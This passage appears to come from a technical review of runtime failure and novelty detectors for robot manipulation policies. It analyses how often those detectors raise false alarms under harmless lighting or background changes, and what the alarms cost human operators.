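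Xu and colleagues interpret a threshold crossing in FAIL-Detect as grounds to reject the hypothesis that the input is in-distribution. Rejecting it is correct when a new lamp changes the lighting, whether or not the policy succeeds.

An engineer could recalibrate on 20 successful runs under the new lamp. In the example, the threshold would have to rise to about 44 to bring the false-alarm rate back to 10%. The detector would then be much less useful, because an arm off course by the same amount would push only 6% of single scores over the threshold, compared with 46% before. Recalibration changes only the threshold, so the detector still measures distance from the old centre. Retraining the detector on data from the new lighting would move the centre too, but the engineer would have to collect those data.

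Xu and colleagues compared thresholds from the original scenes with thresholds recalibrated for each new setting. In simulation, they raised the camera by 10 cm partway through the rollout, and the original thresholds still worked well. They also had a two-armed robot fold a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, and wipe up a spill with a green towel instead of the white and grey ones from training. On these tasks, most detectors did worse with the original thresholds, and in some cases a detector flagged every successful rollout.

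These results only partly match the lamp example. Crumpling a towel changes the correct movements as well as the image. The green towel is closer to a purely visual change, but it was not harmless, because the policy usually failed with it. Xu and colleagues also found that many successful rollouts in the new settings were slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. If so, worse behaviour, rather than the towel's colour, caused some of the alarms.

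### Lasting changes and brief spikes

A single score above the threshold is enough to flag a rollout, so a lasting change of scene usually triggers an alarm almost immediately. Under the new lamp in the example, the chance of an alarm is 81% at the first score and more than 99% by the third, when the robot may hardly have moved. A real failure, such as a slipped grip, can raise the score only once it begins.

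The 2025 study by Römer and colleagues contains a real case of this pattern. A mobile robot had to push a chair under a table, and the test rollouts began with the chair in new positions. The clustering detector flagged all 20 rollouts, although about two-thirds succeeded, and it flagged the failed ones at practically the first step. A new chair position also changes the correct movements, so the change was not purely visual, but the difference from the training data was likewise present from the start.

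One common remedy is to combine scores over a time window. Römer and colleagues add up the most recent scores, reasoning that policies can often handle a brief unfamiliar moment but not a long series of them. If a passing shadow adds 16 to a single score, it raises a ten-score average by only 1.6, but if a new lamp adds 16 on average to every score, the ten-score average rises by the full 16.

Averaging can make a lasting change easier to detect. It smooths out random variation in the calibration rollouts, so the threshold in the example falls from 10.6 to below 4, while the average under the new lamp is still about 18. If the detector adds up scores from the start of the rollout, as Römer and colleagues' detector does, the window mainly delays the alarm until the second or third score.

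In their tests, windows sharply reduced false alarms compared with judging each score separately, as one would expect if many of those alarms came from isolated spikes. The best window length varied widely between detectors. By a measure that also rewards early detection, it was 40 scores for the clustering detector and 15 for logpZO, while RND-OE did best with no window.

A threshold that varies over time doesn't remove a constant offset either. FAIL-Detect averages the calibration scores at each moment of the task and adds a margin, chosen so that a successful rollout stays below the threshold throughout with the desired probability. This allows for parts of the task where scores are normally higher, but the threshold is still based on scores recorded under the old lamp.

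Römer and colleagues also tested a simpler time-varying threshold that treats each timestep separately and doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate for the whole rollout. If each of 20 independent scores had a 10% chance of crossing its limit, 88% of successful rollouts would trigger an alarm even in familiar lighting. The actual rate would be lower because successive scores in a real rollout are similar, but the guarantee still has to cover the whole rollout because each timestep adds another chance of a false alarm.

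Subtracting each rollout's initial score would not fully correct for the offset in the example, because the term 2*dv* makes the scores fluctuate about four times as widely under the new lamp. It would also hide harmful changes that are present from the start, such as a moved camera.

### Does it help to score embeddings instead of pixels?

Römer and colleagues found that RND performed significantly worse on raw images than on embeddings. They argue that because the image encoder is trained together with the policy, its embeddings leave out details that don't matter for the actions. Reusing the encoder also lets the detector learn from a smaller set of rollouts. However, their comparison doesn't show that embeddings exclude lighting or background, because the unfamiliar scenes differed mainly in the shapes, sizes and positions of objects.

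Training puts little pressure on an encoder to remove such information. Imitation learning penalises a policy for wrong actions on the training data. If every demonstration took place under the same lamp, a brightness value in the embedding causes no errors, so training does not push the network to delete it. Later layers can give the value little weight. The policy then ignores the lamp, but the embedding still records its brightness, as with *v* in the example.

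Varied training data can help in two ways. The encoder may learn to discard brightness because it no longer correlates with any particular action. A detector trained on the same data is also less likely to flag a change in brightness, even when the embedding still records it. Neither benefit extends to kinds of change missing from the data.

Pretrained models may retain even more irrelevant detail, because their image networks have also learned to relate pictures to text, and colours and background objects are useful for that. In the 2026 study by Römer and colleagues, SmolVLA's embedding consisted of values from the middle layer of its vision-language network, covering the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state. The part of the policy that generates actions can give almost no weight to the values for a piece of fruit in the background, but the detector's input still includes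 them. The monitor that flagged most of the successful bowl rollouts used these embeddings rather than raw pixels.

In the two-part example, the detector could avoid the false alarms by scoring only *u*. But in a real embedding, engineers do not know in advance which combinations of values the action depends on, and these may differ between reaching for a bowl and putting it down. A detector that ignored brightness would also fail to raise an alarm when the room became too dark for the camera to show the bowl.

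## How often do novelty detectors flag runs that succeed?

The most direct measurement comes from the 2026 study by Römer and colleagues, the source of the bowl example. Besides their real-robot test, they ran two novelty detectors, RND-OE and logpZO, on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus, where only one kind of change affects each rollout. When the lighting or background changed, both detectors flagged about 70% of the rollouts in which the robot finished its task, although the researchers had set the thresholds to flag about 10%.

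### Six kinds of change in simulation

The policy was again SmolVLA, this time trained on the demonstrations from all four LIBERO suites. The test used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long, the suite with the longest tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. Römer and colleagues recorded 30 rollouts for each task under each of six families of change, 1,800 in all. Each of the 30 used a different variant of the change. They left out the seventh family, reworded instructions, because the policy succeeded in only 6% of those rollouts. The results are averages over three training runs that differ only in their random seed.

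Each detector used every tenth frame of the policy's training demonstrations as its reference for familiar input. The threshold for each task was the 90% quantile of the highest scores in 20 successful, unperturbed rollouts.

| What changed | Policy success | RND-OE: TPR | RND-OE: TNR | logpZO: TPR | logpZO: TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 60% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Background | 55% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
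| Sensor noise | 37% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Camera viewpoint | 34% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Robot's starting pose | 39% | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Object layout | 64% | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Under changed lighting, the false-alarm rate was 71% for RND-OE and 73% for logpZO. Under changed backgrounds, it was 67% for both. A threshold set at a plain quantile of 20 values may allow a rate of 14% rather than 10%, but the observed rates are still far higher. The lowest rate in the table was 50%, for logpZO under changed layouts.

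Chance does not plausibly explain a gap this large. Under changed lighting, a 60% success rate in 300 rollouts gives about 180 successes, and unlucky thresholds on a few tasks would largely average out over ten tasks. But the figures are too rough to rank families with similar results. The standard deviation of the TNR across seeds under changed lighting was 0.10 for RND-OE and 0.13 for logpZO, so lighting may be no worse than background.

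The false-alarm rates in the table were highest for changes that affect only the image and leave the correct movements the same. Rates were 67% to 78% for these four families (lighting, background, noise and camera), and 50% to 57% for the two families that can also alter the correct movements (starting pose and layout). One likely reason is that a new lamp or wall texture changes most of the image, while a moved object changes a small part of it.

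The alarms carried some information about the outcome. Under changed lighting or backgrounds, the detectors flagged nearly every failed rollout, and failed rollouts were about 1.4 to 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as successful ones. A detector that responded only to the visual change would have flagged both equally often.

Some of the excess over 10% is not specific to novelty detectors. Three monitors based on the policy's planned actions also exceeded the target on these rollouts, with average false-alarm rates of 25% to 34%, compared with 65% for RND-OE and 63% for logpZO.

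### Fruit and pans on a real table

The real-robot test had the same structure but was much smaller. It used a separate detector for each task, and 85 of the 152 rollouts succeeded.

| Task | RND-OE: TPR | RND-OE: TNR | logpZO: TPR | logpZO: TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a bowl on a plate | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Stack a bowl on three others | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Put a Lego brick in a drawer and close it | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
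| Mean of the three tasks | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

On average, RND-OE flagged 60% of the successful rollouts and logpZO flagged 51%. These rates are close to the 57% and 50% for changed layouts in simulation, a group that also includes rollouts with extra objects. The agreement may be partly luck, since with only 85 successes, each rate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

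The results for single tasks are even less certain. RND-OE raised more false alarms than logpZO on the bowl and drawer tasks but fewer on the stacking task. The researchers repeated the calibration with three different sets of 10 rollouts, and the TNR had a standard deviation of 0.20 for logpZO on the stacking task and for RND-OE on the drawer task. An engineer who calibrated only once could have gotten a noticeably better or worse monitor without knowing it.

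The study does not report how often this policy succeeded without the new objects, so it is unclear how many of the 67 failures the fruit and pans caused. This uncertainty does not affect the false-alarm rates, which are calculated only from successful runs.

### Push-T, a test without any change of scene

Römer and colleagues also tested the detectors on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped object onto a target. The test scenes came from the same distribution as the training scenes. The false-alarm rate was 14% for RND-OE (TNR 0.86) and 13% for logpZO (TNR 0.87). These rates are almost exactly what a threshold set at the plain 90% quantile of 20 calibration scores allows, so the thresholds worked as designed when the scene distribution had not changed.

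The difference between these rates and the 70% does not isolate the effect of the change of scene, because Push-T differs in other ways too. Its policy is a small model trained from scratch on 50 demonstrations, and it succeeds in only 20% of rollouts. The detectors there score a vector of 66 numbers, while for SmolVLA they score a far longer vector, made up of the values of an entire layer of the vision-language network. The Push-T task is also two-dimensional and involves no arm or gripper.

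The study does not report the false-alarm rate from a proper control, which would run the same SmolVLA policies on the same ten LIBERO-Long tasks without perturbations and score rollouts not used for calibration. In theory, about 10% to 14% of new unperturbed successes should trigger alarms on average, because the calibration rollouts came from the same policies and tasks. A much higher rate would mean something was wrong with the calibration, such as a difference in the objects' starting positions between the two sets of rollouts.

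The Push-T results also show that a low false-alarm rate means little on its own. RND-OE flagged 15% of the failed rollouts and 14% of the successful ones, so its alarms were practically unrelated to the outcome.

Römer and colleagues cite average true-negative rates of 54% for RND-OE and 58% for logpZO when they discuss how well monitors tolerate harmless unfamiliar situations. These averages cover Push-T, LIBERO-Plus and the real robot. Push-T contains no unfamiliar scenes, so including it makes the detectors look better than they were in changed scenes. Without it, the average false-alarm rates rise from 46% and 42% to about 60%.

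### What a single threshold leaves open

Each detector had one threshold per task, so the study gives one pair of TPR and TNR for each kind of change. These are the rates an operator would see after calibrating in the old scene. Readers can't tell from them whether a better threshold would let the scores separate successes from failures in the new scene.

Suppose the threshold is 10, successful rollouts under a new lamp score between 8 and 15, and failed ones score between 20 and 30. The detector flags every failure and most of the successes. Raising the threshold to 18 would remove all the false alarms without missing any failure. If the failed rollouts instead scored between 11 and 16, no threshold could separate them from the successes. Either case could produce the measured TPR of 1.00 and TNR of 0.29.

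A threshold sweep would distinguish the two. Researchers plot the TPR against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

The single point for RND-OE under changed lighting constrains the AUROC very little. The curve must pass through a false-alarm rate of 0.71 and a TPR of 1.00, and it never falls from left to right. The area under it could therefore be anywhere from 0.29, if the TPR stays at 0 until that point, to 1, if the TPR reaches 1 at a false-alarm rate of 0. If the curve lies on or above the straight line from the origin to that point, the minimum is about 0.65, so the separation could still be anywhere from weak to perfect.

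The sweep should be run separately for each kind of change. Camera changes caused more policy failures than lighting changes. If they also raised novelty scores more, pooling the two could produce a fairly high AUROC even when the detector could not distinguish successes from failures within either group.

The measured false-alarm rates would still matter even if a detector had a good AUROC. The engineer has to choose a threshold before the lighting changes. AUROC is calculated by sweeping the threshold, so it shows only how well the detector could do if the engineer had labelled rollouts from the new lighting to choose one.

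### One policy, and researchers with a rival monitor

SmolVLA was a middling policy in this test. It succeeded in 79% of unperturbed rollouts, and several policies in the LIBERO-Plus comparison by Fei and colleagues were more robust to changes in lighting and background. The false-alarm rate could be even higher for a stronger policy. The rate covers only successful rollouts, so it excludes any that SmolVLA fails under the harshest lighting. A stronger policy might succeed in those rollouts, and the detector could still flag them.

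Under changed lighting, RND-OE flagged 71% of the successful rollouts, which made up 60% of the total, and all of the failed ones, for about 83% of rollouts overall. If a policy with the same embeddings succeeded in every rollout and the detector's scores stayed the same, the false-alarm rate would be roughly 83%. But a stronger policy would normally have different embeddings, and more varied training data could make the detector less sensitive to the lighting change, so the rate could also be lower.

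As in the towel tests of Xu and colleagues, rollouts that succeed after a change of scene may be slow or clumsy, and some of the false alarms could be reactions to that rather than to the lamp. But alarms on failed rollouts came on average within the first fifth of the longest rollout's duration, which suggests that slow or clumsy movement is not the main cause under changed lighting. The study doesn't give alarm times for successful rollouts.

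The comparison also calls for caution because weak results for novelty detectors favor the competing monitor that Römer and colleagues propose. But two of them, Ralf Römer and Angela Schoellig, had also introduced RND-OE in the 2025 study, so a careless implementation of it is less likely. The team trained both detectors on the same data as the policies and applied the same calibration rule to every monitor.

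Some of their choices may still have put the novelty detectors at a disadvantage. They kept most network settings from the original studies, which used smaller policies, even though SmolVLA's embedding is much longer. They also ran logpZO without the time window that had helped it in the 2025 study, though a window helps little with a lasting change such as a new lamp. Using another layer of SmolVLA, or reducing the embedding to fewer dimensions, might have changed the results more.

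### Do other studies find the same?

A replication would need to test an observation-based novelty detector on harmless visual changes and report its false-alarm rate at a threshold set beforehand. Several other studies meet some of these conditions. *SAFE* (2025) introduces a failure detector for VLAs and compares it with RND and logpZO. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector of unfamiliar features with a check on the policy's actions.

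| Study | Novelty detectors tested | What changed | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, 2026 | RND-OE, logpZO | Six LIBERO-Plus families; new objects on a real table | Mostly visual; starting pose and some layouts geometric |
| Römer and colleagues, 2025 | RND-OE, logpZO, clustering | Mainly shapes, sizes and positions of objects | Mostly geometric |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | RND variant, logpZO, clustering | Camera height; crumpled towel; towel colour | Both |
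| *SAFE* | RND, logpZO, clustering, simple distances | The task itself | Neither in isolation |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Distance between last-layer features | Six real tasks; LIBERO-Plus | Real tasks do not isolate either; LIBERO-Plus has both |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Seven LIBERO-Plus families | Both, plus reworded instructions |

The closest support comes from the two 2025 studies, where some detectors had false-alarm rates of 100% in the chair and towel tests. But the chair test changed the geometry, and the towel tests changed the movements or made the policy fail in most rollouts. Xu and colleagues tested a purely visual change, a 10 cm camera shift, and the original thresholds still worked. This is a partial counterexample to the false-alarm rates of 68% to 78% under camera changes on LIBERO-Plus, though those changes are more varied and include larger ones, which may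 explain the difference.

*SAFE* reports AUROC, which summarizes a detector's performance across thresholds, but not for changes of scene. The researchers held back three of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks when they trained the detectors. They used published policies already fine-tuned on LIBERO, so the held-back tasks were new to the detectors but presumably familiar to the policies. In that respect, the tasks resemble a harmless visual change, such as a new lamp, that the detector hasn't seen but the policy can ignore. The AUROC of RND and logpZO was about 2 to 9 percentage points lower on these tasks than on the detectors' training tasks, depending on the policy.

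The choice of policy mattered much more. On familiar tasks, RND had an AUROC of 0.53 with OpenVLA, barely better than chance, and 0.89 with π0-FAST. Because policies differ this much, it is hard to guess from RND-OE's results with other models how well it could separate successful runs from failed ones with SmolVLA under new lighting. *SAFE* also found the clustering detector weaker than most of the other feature-based scores, with an average AUROC of 0.64 on familiar tasks and 0.58 on held-back ones.

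Seligmann and colleagues compare their method with three monitors based on actions or on the policy's training loss, but not with RND or logpZO. Their novelty score is the Mahalanobis distance, which divides a deviation from the training data by the normal spread in that direction, so a small shift counts heavily in a feature that normally varies little. They compute it on the features just before the policy outputs its actions. These features may retain less irrelevant detail than those from the middle layer that RND-OE scored.

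For the real tasks, their main results are areas under precision-recall curves, which again summarise all thresholds at once. On a block task, the novelty score reached 0.83 with one policy and 0.73 with another. These values cannot be converted into false-alarm rates. Random scores would, on average, give an area equal to the share of rollouts that failed, so an area that is impressive for a policy that rarely fails can be poor for one that often does.

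Zhang and colleagues state most plainly the general claim that standard novelty detectors flag unfamiliar but competent rollouts and so cause unnecessary human takeovers. However, they test no such detector, so their argument does not count as a second measurement.

Their experiment still helps interpret the 70%, because they set thresholds differently. They calibrated three monitors that score how the policy generates its actions, using 1,203 rollouts. About five-sixths of these rollouts had LIBERO-Plus perturbations. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of about 10% and measured 8.5% to 10.2% on the remaining rollouts. The rates stayed near the target because the calibration and remaining rollouts contained the same mixture of changes. Römer and colleagues calibrated only on unperturbed scenes, so comparing the two sets of false-alarm rates cannot show which type of monitor is better.

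At those thresholds, the three monitors flagged 61% to 78% of the failures. Calibrating RND-OE and logpZO on the same mixture would show how many failures they still detect when their false-alarm rate is held near 10%. That rate could be much higher under changed lighting even if it is 10% overall, so the results would have to be reported separately for each kind of change.

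## What do false alarms cost in halts and help requests?

The workload a monitor creates depends on both its error rates and how often the policy fails. In Römer and colleagues' simulated test with changed lighting, the policy succeeded in 60% of rollouts. In 100 rollouts, the novelty detector RND-OE would flag all 40 failures and about 43 of the 60 successes. A robot that halted at every alarm would stop about 83 times, and fewer than half of those stops would be warranted.

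### From detector rates to precision

Taking the ratio of warranted to needless alarms separates the policy's contribution to precision from the detector's. With *p* again the share of rollouts that fail:

warranted alarms / needless alarms = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [TPR / (1 − TNR)]

The left bracket is the odds that a rollout fails, and the right bracket is the factor by which an alarm raises those odds. For RND-OE under changed lighting, the factor is 1.00 / 0.71, or 1.4. An alarm therefore raises the odds of failure from 0.67 (40 to 60) to 0.94, which gives a precision of 48%. Halting every rollout without a detector would give a precision of 40%.

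The same calculation for other conditions, per 100 rollouts:

| What changed | Failures | Warranted alarms | Needless alarms | Precision | Precision of halting every rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 40 | 40 | 43 | 48% | 40% |
| Background | 45 | 45 | 37 | 55% | 45% |
| Camera viewpoint | 66 | 66 | 27 | 71% | 66% |
| New objects on a real table | 44 | 43 | 34 | 56% | 44% |

Precision is highest for camera changes, where most alarms are correct because the policy usually fails. But an alarm there raises the odds of failure by a factor of only 1.3, the smallest for any type of change.

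These counts are approximate because Römer and colleagues calculate the TPR and TNR for each task and then average over tasks. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts on one task and 30% on another, and the detector's false-alarm rates are 60% and 82%. The average success rate is then 60% and the average false-alarm rate is 71%, as in the lighting test. In 50 rollouts of each task, the detector would raise 39 false alarms, but calculating from the averages gives 43.

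The table also counts each rollout at most once, however many alarms the detector raises. A new lamp stays on after the operator dismisses an alarm, so the next score is likely to cross the threshold too. In the simulated rollouts, the policy carried out 25 actions between predictions and ran for 140 to 520 timesteps, which gave the detector roughly 6 to 21 chances to raise an alarm. The operator could mute the detector for the rest of the rollout, but it would then miss a later gripper slip.

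### What happens when the policy improves

Suppose the policy improves to 95% success under the new lighting, and RND-OE still flags the same shares of failures and successes. In 100 rollouts, it would flag all 5 failures and 67 of the 95 successes. Its precision would fall to 7%, barely above the 5% from halting every rollout.

This calculation assumes that the detector's rates stay fixed, but they could rise or fall with a better policy. Even a good detector's precision falls as failures become rarer. Zhang and colleagues' best monitor caught 77.9% of failures and flagged 8.5% of successes. At those rates, its precision would be 86% with 40 failures per 100 rollouts and 33% with 5. These figures are not comparable with RND-OE's because the thresholds were calibrated differently. When 5% of rollouts fail, even a detector that catches every failure can flag no more than 5.3% of successes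 if at least half of its alarms are to be warranted.

Small test sets with many failures can therefore make a monitor look much more precise than it would be in use. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a policy's internal features. In a real-robot task with a stove, it caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. Its precision was 89%, but 11 of the 19 attempts had failed. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, its precision would be about 23% for a policy that fails 5% of the time.

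Römer and colleagues' real-robot rollouts lasted about 11 to 33 seconds (160 to 500 timesteps at 15 per second), so a rough estimate of hourly help requests can assume one rollout per minute, including time to reset the scene. With the 95% policy and the lighting rates above, RND-OE would raise about 43 alarms an hour, 40 of them needless. If each alarm took a minute of the operator's time, one robot would occupy the operator for most of the hour. A perfect monitor would raise three alarms an hour, so the same operator could in principle look after 20 robots, though some of their alarms would coincide.

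The robot loses more autonomy if a person takes over at each alarm. At the measured success rate of 60%, it would finish only 17 of 100 rollouts alone, compared with 60 without a monitor. The person would complete the other 83, including 43 that the robot would have finished without help.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Low precision does not by itself make a monitor useless. Halting pays when

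probability of failure given an alarm × harm avoided by halting > cost of the halt

Precision estimates the probability that an alarm is correct. The harm avoided is the harm the failure would have caused minus any harm that still occurs after the halt. If halting prevents only half of the failures, the average harm avoided is half as large.

Two invented cases show how much the answer depends on the task. In both, a halt costs one minute of an operator's time and always prevents the failure. In the cheap case, the robot drops a bowl and someone spends three minutes putting the scene back in order. In the costly case, it drops a tray of laboratory samples that take eight hours to replace. The table gives the minutes saved per 100 rollouts, compared with never halting, using RND-OE's lighting rates:

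| Failure | Policy success | Halt at each alarm | Halt every rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl (3 minutes) | 60% | 37 | 20 |
| Bowl (3 minutes) | 95% | −57 | −85 |
| Samples (480 minutes) | 60% | 19,117 | 19,100 |
| Samples (480 minutes) | 95% | 2,328 | 2,300 |

For the bowl, a halt is worthwhile only if the probability of failure is above one third. The detector saves time with the weaker policy, but with the stronger one it wastes time and the operator would do better to switch it off. For the samples, a halt is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above only about 0.2%, so a precision of 7% is more than enough.

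But checking every rollout would protect the samples just as well as the detector does. With the 95% policy, the detector saves only 28 minutes of checking per 100 rollouts, from the 28 successes it doesn't flag. In general, a detector improves the decision only if the break-even probability lies between the failure rate of the rollouts it doesn't flag and the failure rate of those it does. If the break-even probability is below that range, the operator should check every rollout, and if it is above, none. The calculation also leaves out any harm the robot does during a rollout that ends in success.

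Researchers often assume, without testing it, that a halt prevents the failure. If half of the interventions failed in the bowl example, halting at alarms would lose 23 minutes per 100 rollouts even with the 60% policy. *RESCUE* (2026) presents a way to test monitors and interventions together. It restores saved states of the robot and policy, measures whether a given intervention can still recover the task, and expresses the results as the cost of completing it. Restoring a state lets researchers compare what happens with and without the intervention, which they cannot do from a single halted rollout. According to *Body and Soul*, *RESCUE* found that alarms can arrive too late to help and can also prompt unnecessary intervention.

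### What interventions cost people

Some researchers have directly measured how help requests affect the people who answer them, mostly in interactive imitation learning, where a person takes control during difficult moments and the policy then learns from the corrections. In "robot-gated" versions, the robot decides when to ask for help, so the person doesn't have to supervise it constantly.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the supervisor's burden as

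burden = *L* × *C* + *D*

Here *C* is the number of times control switches between robot and person, *D* is the number of actions the person performs, and *L* is the time per switch, measured in actions. A switch takes time because the person has to stop other work, take the controls and understand the scene. The total is 20*L* + 20 if the person takes over 10 times for 2 actions each, but 4*L* + 20 if they take over twice for 10 actions each.

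A false alarm that the operator inspects and dismisses involves two switches and no actions, so it takes 2*L* of the operator's time. If a switch takes 30 seconds, the 43 needless alarms per 100 rollouts under changed lighting would take 43 minutes. A remote operator who needs only 5 seconds per switch would lose about 7 minutes.

Hoque and colleagues tested their method on a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a crumpled cloth. They compared it with SafeDAgger, an earlier method that asks for help when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger asks for help on the same grounds but keeps the person in control until the robot's proposed actions closely match theirs. Totals over 10 trials each:

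| Method | Successes | Switches of control | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 |

LazyDAgger required more human actions than SafeDAgger but less than half as many switches between robot and human control. By the burden formula, LazyDAgger's burden is lower whenever a switch takes more than 0.28 times as long as an action. Both methods used the same test for requesting help, so SafeDAgger's extra switches came largely from returning control to the robot too soon. So the number of help requests depends on how an intervention ends as well as how often the monitor raises an alarm.

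*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the operator set a budget for help requests in advance. The robot asks for help if a state is novel or if the policy seems unlikely to complete the task from there. An operator who can attend to 1% of timesteps sets the threshold for each condition at the 99th percentile of the scores seen so far. Hoque and colleagues argue that novelty alone is insufficient because it doesn't measure how precise the next movement has to be. For example, moving a fork close to someone's mouth is risky even in a familiar scene.

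Either score can trigger a request, so the actual rate could approach 2%. Percentiles of past scores also cannot guarantee the budget after the scene changes, for the same reason that a conformal threshold loses its guarantee. However, a new lamp may affect ThriftyDAgger less than RND-OE, because ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by how much several versions of the policy disagree about the next action.

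In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best algorithm, ThriftyDAgger improved people's performance on their own task by 58% and the robots' performance by 80%. It also required fewer switches and caused less mental load and frustration. The result suggests that badly timed requests distract people. But the algorithms differ in several ways, so the study doesn't measure the effect of a single false alarm.

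Help requests can also have a benefit that the burden formula omits, because the person's corrections become training data. Zhang and colleagues' robot initially could not complete a block-stacking task on its own. Retraining after 30 episodes in which an expert took over at an alarm raised its average success rate to 96.7%. With the same controller and amount of data, success reached only 58.3% when a skilled person chose when to intervene. The number of needless takeovers is unknown, but even a needless one may provide useful data, for instance by recording the task under the new lamp.

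### A new lamp or several valid actions?

False alarms also occur when nothing in the scene has changed. Suppose some demonstrators reached around a mug on the left and others on the right. Two versions of a policy trained on these demonstrations may propose different sides. A monitor that measures their disagreement could then raise an alarm, even though the scene is familiar and either side would work.

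Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, found that two ensemble methods, ThriftyDAgger and PATO, produced many false positives, especially when the gripper was about to grasp or release an object. They attribute these to the variety of valid actions in the training data. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate added more false positives early in the task, because its estimated chance of success tended to rise as the robot made progress.

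A third monitor, MoMaRT, scores how badly an autoencoder reconstructs the camera image. It had the opposite problem and missed many failures. When a robot misses a tight hole by a few millimetres, only a few pixels change.

Liu and colleagues compare the timesteps that a monitor flags with those at which a supervisor chose to intervene. Their overlap score is the number of timesteps marked by both divided by the number marked by either. It was 0.04 to 0.20 for ThriftyDAgger and 0.21 to 0.32 for their own monitor, which learns from past interventions. Missed failures and needless alarms both lower this score, and the paper doesn't give false-positive rates. The human labels reflect one person's sense of risk on each task, so some interventions may have interrupted rollouts that would have succeeded.

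The timing of help seems to matter a good deal. Liu and colleagues kept the number of interventions similar when comparing their monitor with other methods. In the third round of a real coffee-pod packing task, the robot and person together succeeded 92.5% of the time with this monitor and 57.5% with ThriftyDAgger. However, the method starts with a full round of human monitoring to collect its training labels, which takes substantial human effort.

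Under changed lighting, RND-OE raised needless alarms in 43 of 60 successes. At the 10% to 14% rate expected in familiar scenes, 6 to 8 of the 60 would have triggered alarms anyway. The change of lighting would therefore account for roughly 35 of the 43 alarms, including any caused by clumsier movement under the new light. The study lacks the unperturbed control needed to confirm this estimate.

The experiments by Hoque and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues do not isolate visual change. One LazyDAgger simulation changed the cloth's colour but also made the cloth less stiff. All these experiments took place in simulators or laboratories, so they cannot show what share of help requests in everyday use comes from harmless visual change.

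### How operators may respond to repeated false alarms

An operator who receives 13 needless alarms for every warranted one may start to answer more slowly or dismiss alarms without looking. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which presents another failure monitor for VLAs, warns that false positives may disrupt tasks and worsen the user's experience, but does not measure either effect. *LazyDAgger* cites earlier research suggesting that frequent switches make it harder to do other work at the same time or to understand the situation well enough to help. The ThriftyDAgger user study measured mental load and frustration, which may affect trust, but these measures do not show whether people stop responding to alarms.

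Ignoring alarms could greatly reduce safety. If an operator ignored half of the alarms at random, they could prevent at most half of the failures, even with a detector that flagged every one. With the 95% policy, they would still answer about 34 needless alarms per 100 rollouts. Operators who can see the camera image might do better than chance, because they could recognise that the lamp has changed and quickly dismiss the alarm. But the same habit could lead them to dismiss an alarm when the gripper has also missed the bowl.

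## Does monitoring the policy's actions reduce false alarms?

In the two-number embedding example, a new lamp pushed the novelty score over its threshold even though the policy's action stayed the same. A monitor that scored the action instead of the embedding would have given the same score as before. Several research groups have built monitors that score actions, and these often raise fewer false alarms than novelty detectors. In a 2026 study, Römer and colleagues changed the lighting in simulation and found that three action-based monitors flagged 21% to 34% of the successful rollouts, while the novelty detector RND-OE flagged 71%. But action-based monitors can also miss failures, and on the real robot two of the three missed most of them.

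A monitor can only look for signs of uncertainty in the policy's output, because it has no correct action to compare a planned action with. STAC checks whether successive plans agree, ACE checks whether many samples of one plan scatter, and VFD checks whether two trained copies of the policy agree. Engineers can set a threshold for each method's score from successful rollouts, as they can for a novelty detector.

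### STAC compares successive plans

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) introduced STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency) in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. STAC compares the actions where successive chunks overlap. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, SmolVLA predicted 50 actions, carried out 25 and predicted again, so the last 25 actions of the old chunk covered the same period as the first 25 of the new one. The two sets should roughly match if the policy is working normally.

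Comparing one old chunk with one new chunk would be unreliable, because the policy generates them by random sampling. STAC instead samples a batch of chunks at each step (32 in the LIBERO-Plus tests) and measures the distance between the two batches. A common choice of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a similarity that is 1 for identical plans and close to 0 for very different ones. In its squared form,

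distance = mean similarity within the old batch + mean similarity within the new batch − 2 × mean similarity between the batches.

Take again the mug that the robot can reach around on the left or on the right:

| Old batch | New batch | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All left | All left | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |

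The bottom row shows the erratic behaviour that STAC should detect. In the middle row, the policy has merely settled on one of two good routes, but the distance still rises. Römer and colleagues (2025) identify this as a weakness of STAC in tasks with several valid actions. In their block-sorting task, STAC caught 9% of the failures and flagged 14% of the successes.

Agia and colleagues add up the distances over the whole rollout, so slight but persistent jitter eventually triggers an alarm. Römer and colleagues found that such running totals pick out failed rollouts mainly because those rollouts last longer, which makes the alarms late.

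### ACE measures how widely the samples scatter

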